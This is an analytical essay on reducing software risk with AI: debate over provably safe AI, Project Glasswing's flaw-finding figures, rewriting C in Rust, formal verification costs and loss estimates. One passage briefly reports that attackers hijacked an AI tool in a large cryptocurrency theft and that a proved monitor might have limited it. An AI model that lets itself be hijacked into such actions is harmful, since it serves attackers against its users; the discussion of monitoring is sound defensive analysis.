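Ammann's example of a good simplified model is the simulation used to train a Google DeepMind table-tennis robot, which represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. In Google DeepMind's tests, the robot won 13 of 29 matches against people, though none against advanced players. This is evidence that a simple model can be useful, but not that anyone can show such a model to be sound, and Ammann notes that this one has no certified limit on its error. She proposes a monitor that detects deviations from the model and switches to a backup, which is reasonable where problems develop slowly enough for the backup to take over. She concedes that today's verified physical systems are simpler than the ones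 she has in mind and take a great deal of labour, and she is counting on AI to help build the models.

### Omohundro's reply: bridges and design rules

Steve Omohundro, who proposed provably safe AI with Tegmark in 2023, answered Dickson with the example of bridges. Millions of them stand for decades because engineers follow design rules based on long experience. An AI that designs a bridge could supply a machine-checked proof that the design follows every rule, so nobody would have to trust the AI or an expert who might be careless or corrupt.

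Another participant objected that the rules work because their users want the bridge to stand. Someone who wanted it to collapse could probably follow every rule and exploit whatever the rules leave out. The sorting program example had the same problem of a weak specification. Omohundro agreed that current engineering rules would not withstand powerful adversaries. He wants proofs that cover every attack available to a specified class of attackers, but someone has to list what those attackers can do to a bridge.

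They also discussed the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, which collapsed in 2024 when a container ship lost power and hit it, killing six people. A sceptic asked how anyone could prove that a ship won't lose power. The calculation is hopeless in a model at the level of basic physics but trivial on a circuit diagram, where power sources never fail.

Omohundro accepted that proof can't prevent physical failures, but he thinks it can put accurate limits on their probability and help engineers design systems in which a failure does less damage. He added that he and Tegmark mainly want proofs for mundane questions, such as whether a computation ran correctly or where a component came from, and that they would not start with judging DNA sequences or steering cars through cities.

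Dickson and Ammann therefore disagree less than the exchange suggests. Dickson is right about the cases he cares about most, and neither reply offers a way to prove a DNA sequence harmless. Ammann is right about equipment like the cold store, where engineers can measure the disturbances, leave a margin and fall back on a simple backup. Power grids probably lie in between. Their physics is well understood, but their operators also have to allow for the weather, millions of customers and attackers.

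Attackers are a particular problem for the limits on probability that Omohundro hopes for. Dalrymple mentions that nuclear plants often have to show a chance of dangerous failure below 1 in 10,000 per year. Part of the evidence for such a figure has to come from records of how often pumps and generators have broken down, and nobody can use those records to estimate how often an attacker will sabotage the equipment.

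## Proving, rewriting or patching: which reduces most risk

There are records of how many software flaws people find and how many of those attackers use. *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (Loupia, 2026) reports that by mid-November 2026, the organizations that assign ID numbers to security flaws had recorded more than 100,000 new ones that year, over twice the total for 2025. The security company VulnCheck says researchers found most of them with the help of AI.

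Attackers exploit only a small fraction of published flaws. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) counted 495 flaws with new evidence of exploitation in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4% of the flaws published in those months. The ratio was 2.7% in late 2023, and it fell because the number of published flaws grew much faster than the number of exploited ones. But the median time between publication and known exploitation also fell, from 120 days in 2025 to 80.

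Defenders can use AI to find and patch flaws one by one, rewrite old code in a language that rules out a common type of flaw, or prove that chosen components meet a specification.

### Finding and patching: Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to find flaws in important software before attackers do. It pledged $100m in model credits and $4m in donations for open-source security, according to 量子位's *Claude狂挖3.8万个漏洞，竟然管挖不管埋？* (2026). About 50 partners received Claude Mythos Preview to search their own code. By June they had found more than 10,000 flaws, as Davison (2026) reports in *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*.

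Anthropic also searches open-source software itself. The dashboard that Anthropic (2026) maintains for this work gave the following totals on 2 November:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, many without outside review | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
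| Patched | 629 |

Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, counts 217 fixes, far fewer than 629, with 4,866 more flaws reported to maintainers. Both fix counts come from Anthropic's data. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing* that 629 includes every fix maintainers have released, whereas only 217 flaws are marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger. Neither number includes flaws that partners fixed in their own products.

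Maintainers have a large backlog of reports. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) showed 1,596 reported flaws and 97 patches in May. Over about the next five months, maintainers received about 3,500 more reports and patched 532 flaws. At that rate, the remaining 4,458 reports would take nearly four years to clear, even if no new ones arrived. Some are false alarms that need no patch, but somebody still has to read them.

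Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) attributes the delay to a shortage of people to check findings. The new service sends unchecked reports to projects that ask for them. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the download tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he has published, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were minor and nine still await assessment, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* describes the service as meant for projects that already keep up with their serious reports, which excludes many of the projects that most need help.

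Patching goes much better where there are enough engineers. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in one month, more than in the previous 15 months combined, according to Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*. Galois, which sells formal verification, concludes that defenders will lose a race to find flaws. The number could equally mean that Firefox had a finite stock of findable flaws and now has 423 fewer. The main weakness of patching is that nobody knows how many flaws remain.

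AI can write patches, but a patch can pass its tests and leave the underlying flaw in place. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to fix six flaws. The models seldom closed every known attack route without changing what the program did. The researchers chose hard cases, and stronger models have appeared since, so these results may understate what AI can do now. A machine-checked proof can catch an incomplete patch if the specification covers the remaining attack routes.

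It is hard to measure how many attacks this work has prevented. VulnCheck attributes 442 published flaws to Anthropic and knows of attacks on only two. VulnCheck treats the low number as a sign of hype, but it would also be low if the flaws were fixed before attackers reached them.

### Rewriting C and C++ in Rust

*Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all* (Wallach, 2026) gives an example of the flaw that rewriting removes. A short C program reserves eight bytes for a password, near a variable that records whether the login succeeded. The program never checks the length of the input, so a long enough entry can overwrite that variable and let the user in without the right password.

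Rewriting a program in a memory-safe language removes memory errors but can leave every other mistake intact. When an AI translated a password-checking program into Rust, the new version allocated enough memory for text of any length, so entering overly long text no longer worked as an attack. But the correct password was still written in the program, where anyone who could read the file would find it.

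Wallach puts memory errors at roughly 70% of reported vulnerabilities in critical systems such as Chrome and Windows. They also make up about two thirds of the numbered flaws that Anthropic has published. They are probably a smaller share of the flaws that attackers exploit. A third of the newly exploited flaws in Garrity's count were in content management systems, which run websites, and many of these were in WordPress plugins. Developers write those plugins mainly in PHP, a language that already prevents most memory errors. Rust would not have prevented one of the two exploited flaws from Anthropic's search, a flaw that let attackers inject commands into the database of Ghost, a publishing system.

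The best evidence for memory-safe languages comes from Android, where Google has focused on writing new code in Rust and left much of the old code unchanged. Android's memory-safety vulnerabilities fell from 223 in 2019 to under 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025). Vander Stoep (2025), in *Rust in Android*, reports that memory-safety flaws made up less than 20% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2025. Rust changes also spent about 25% less time in review than C++ changes, and engineers rolled back medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often.

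Google claims its Rust code has over 1,000 times fewer memory vulnerabilities per line than its older C and C++ code. It had found one potential vulnerability in about five million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million, compared with roughly 1,000 per million in the older code. A ratio based on one bug is very imprecise, and people have had much longer to find flaws in the older code. But if ten more turned up in the Rust code, its density would still be about 450 times lower than that of the older code.

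Rust's protection has exceptions. About 4% of Android's Rust code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where the programmer is responsible for some of the checks the compiler normally does. Anthropic's list of flaws includes a serious memory error in Firecracker, Amazon's Rust software for running virtual machines.

Writing new code in Rust does not make C code that has been running for decades any safer. Wallach manages TRACTOR, a DARPA programme that began in June 2025 and pays six teams to automate translation from C to Rust. He quotes an industry estimate that rewriting a billion lines by conventional means would cost $1 trillion, or $1,000 per line.

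AI has made the translation itself very cheap. Arvinte and Cornelius's team at Intel used Claude Opus 4.6 to translate 112,000 lines from libgit2, a version-control library, along with a command-line program that uses it (*IDEAS for TRACTOR*, 2026). The model worked through 4,600 pieces at about 55 cents each, for a total of roughly $2,500, or two cents per line. The result compiled and contained no unsafe code.

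It also crashed immediately on some commands. The model had left several file operations empty, because an empty function still compiles. Developers working with an AI assistant spent eight hours and another $6.50 on repairs, after which one command, `git blame`, gave exactly the right output on a real project. In a separate trial, the best model's translations passed every test for 75 of 80 small test projects.

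Wallach thinks it is harder to produce evidence that the old and new programs behave alike than to produce the translation. Proof could help, since the old program can serve as much of the specification. Galois' *CRISP & CLEAR* describes a TRACTOR project that pairs a translator with a tool intended to guarantee correctness. But somebody has to decide which behaviour to preserve. If the C program crashes when the user leaves out a name, an exact translation should crash too, but most people would prefer one that doesn't.

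Bradley and Sastry, in *The Great Refactor*, propose a $100m non-profit that would translate 100 million lines of widely used open-source code before 2030. They estimate that this would save $2bn. They assume that attackers exploit 0.5% of flaws, that each exploited flaw costs $4.8m, and that fixing any flaw costs $3,000. Avoiding one flaw therefore saves

0.005 × $4,800,000 + $3,000 = $27,000

and a saving of $2bn requires about 74,000 avoided memory flaws, or 740 per million lines. That is close to Google's figure for old C and C++, so the estimate is not absurd, but it depends on people actually replacing the old libraries. The budget also includes only 15 engineers to validate the translations. Over five years, each would have to cover about 6,000 lines every working day, so automatic checks would have to do nearly all of the validation.

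### Comparing the three

| | Patching | Rewriting in Rust | Proving |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it removes | individual flaws of any type | memory errors, outside unsafe code | violations of the specification, under the proof's assumptions |
| Cost | $104m pledged by Anthropic, plus maintainers' time | 2 cents per line to translate in Intel's trial; $1 per line in the Great Refactor's budget | £2.5m–3.5m for each of ARIA's proving teams |
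| Speed | thousands of new candidates a month, but about 100 patches | cheap first drafts, slow validation | a few weeks for tests of over 100 libraries |
| Scale | reports to 680 open-source projects | 5 million lines in Android, mostly new code | 123 libraries, mostly for crashes only; Signal's protocol code |
| Evidence of effect | 629 patches; attacks prevented unknown | Android's memory vulnerabilities down by over three quarters in five years | proved parts withstood HACMS attackers and compiler tests; effect on losses unknown |

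Patching probably reduces the most risk over the next year or two, because patches improve software that people already use and often reach them through automatic updates. Rust has the best evidence of a lasting reduction in risk across a whole product.

Proofs can also remove errors unrelated to memory. Anthropic's list includes a flaw in wolfSSL, a TLS library, that let an attacker forge certificates for any website. A faithful Rust translation would have accepted the same forgeries, but an attempt to prove that the library checks certificates correctly would have failed because of the flaw. Few components have such proofs, so for now proofs can reduce total risk only where much depends on a single component.

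### An illustrative estimate

ARIA estimates that pure cyber accounts for 30–40% of cyberattack losses. It cites two annual reports, Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2025* and Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report*, but shows no calculation. The range is a rough guess, because both reports mainly count break-ins by method, and a method's share of break-ins can differ a lot from its share of losses.

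Suppose pure-cyber losses make up 35% of total losses, and proved components would prevent a fifth of them if everyone who needed the components installed them. Total losses would then fall by 0.35 × 0.2 = 7%. ARIA's full range for the pure-cyber share gives a fall of 6–8%, so uncertainty about that share hardly affects the result. The one-fifth figure is invented and affects the result much more. If proved components prevented only a twentieth of pure-cyber losses, total losses would fall by 1.75%.

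Two further factors reduce the benefit. Adoption is the share of the relevant losses that occur at organisations with the components installed. Switching is the share of the prevented losses that attackers cause anyway by another route or against another victim. The formula becomes

reduction = 7% × adoption × (1 − switching)

| Adoption | No switching | Half of losses return | 90% of losses return |
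|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7% | 3.5% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 3.5% | 1.75% | 0.35% |
| 10% | 0.7% | 0.35% | 0.07% |

Adoption has to be weighted by losses. If half of all organisations install a component but the badly run ones that attackers favour do not, the 10% row may be the right one.

Even a small percentage of cybercrime losses is a large sum. ARIA cites a European Commission estimate that cybercrime cost £5 trillion in 2020, and 0.07% of that is £3.5bn a year, compared with £22m for ARIA's eight projects. But those projects can't be expected to stop a fifth of pure-cyber losses, and estimates of the worldwide cost of cybercrime are notoriously imprecise.

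A recent theft shows how attackers can switch to methods that proofs don't cover. In late October 2026, hackers took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The Record reported that the FBI blamed North Korea. According to Futurism's account of Binance's investigation, the attackers prepared for months, used sham job interviews and hijacked an AI tool. Proofs about a kernel or a parser can't stop an employee from trusting a fake interviewer. A proved monitor could have limited the AI tool's actions, but only if the theft required actions the tool wasn't permitted to take.

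### Getting proved software installed and keeping it proved

Some old software can't yet be formally verified. Banks and governments still run a lot of COBOL, a language from 1959 that every supplier extended in its own way. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* mentions a 1990s attempt to define its meaning formally, whose developers said it covered only "40% of COBOL". A gateway of the kind ARIA favours can be put in front of such a system without proving anything about the COBOL.

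Even where a proved replacement exists, it may be hard to adopt. miTLS offers programs a different set of functions from OpenSSL, so developers would have to rewrite their applications to use it. Code generated from a proof may not match an organisation's style rules, which was an obstacle when Firefox adopted HACL*. Proved software can perform worse than the alternatives, as with CompCert, or better, as with Amazon's cryptography. Proving an existing library, as OSS-Verify does, avoids most of these difficulties because the functions and the code stay nearly the same.

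A proof also covers only one version of the software. Suppose a maintainer learns on a Friday that attackers are exploiting a flaw the specification missed. The patch is ready in an hour, but AI agents will need until Monday to repair the proof. Most maintainers would rightly release the patch at once, so their users would run unproved code over the weekend, or indefinitely if money for the agents runs out. Maintainers need to tell users which release the proof covers so that they don't rely on a guarantee that no longer applies.

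With shared software, it is also unclear who should pay for a proof. If a proof cost £1m and saved each of 1,000 companies £10,000, they would save £10m in total, but no single company would have a reason to spend £1m, and the volunteers who maintain the library would gain least of all. Cheaper proofs would reduce the cost but leave open who should pay. This is a good argument for public or charitable funding, including for upkeep after the first proof.

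Failed proofs can also help attackers, because a proof attempt that gets stuck may show exactly which input breaks the program. If a project publishes proofs for 40 functions but not the 41st, attackers know where to look. With open-source code, keeping the failed attempt private until users have updated delays attackers for only a limited time, because they can run their own AI on the same functions. The libexpat overflow that OSS-Verify found is also on Anthropic's list of reported flaws, so proving adds to the same queue of work for maintainers as searching for bugs does.

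### Small codebases or larger ambitions

The main argument for starting small is that proofs have become disproportionately harder as programs grow. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* combines studies of earlier proofs, chiefly seL4's, and finds that effort grows roughly with the square of code size. Taking seL4 as 20 person-years for 10,000 lines, a program with n lines needs

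20 × (n / 10,000)² person-years

| Software | Lines | By hand | With AI 100 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 10,000 | 20 person-years | 0.2 |
| zlib | 55,000 | 605 | 6 |
| libcurl | 149,000 | about 4,400 | 44 |
| Linux | 40 million | 320 million | 3.2 million |

On these figures, verifying zlib and libcurl becomes feasible, but verifying Linux remains hopeless. Both libraries run on a huge number of devices, so a proof of either one would protect many people.

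The formula is based on very little data, all from proofs written by hand, and it assumes a proof as demanding as seL4's. Proving that a library never crashes should take less work. The article also forecast that AI would speed up verification by only 3 to 10 times over the next few years, which Claude's four-day compiler proof has already exceeded.

The argument for more ambitious projects is that much of the danger is in large programs. Chrome has about 50 million lines of code, and an attacker who finds a flaw elsewhere in the browser may not need to attack a proved compression library. Funders who choose only what is easy today could also spend years on targets that AI will soon handle routinely.

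Dividing a program well can save more work than faster AI. By the formula, 100,000 lines in one piece take 2,000 person-years to verify, but ten separate pieces of 10,000 lines take 200 in total. This works only if each piece has a clear interface and can be verified without looking inside the others. Linux was not built that way, and its parts share a lot of data.

For software like that, the most promising large project may be to prove a small boundary that isolates the risky parts. Engineers could put the browser code that opens files from strangers behind such a boundary, as HACMS did with Linux. They would still have to patch that code, and could rewrite the worst of it in Rust, but if the boundary held, a flaw there would no longer give an attacker the rest of the machine.
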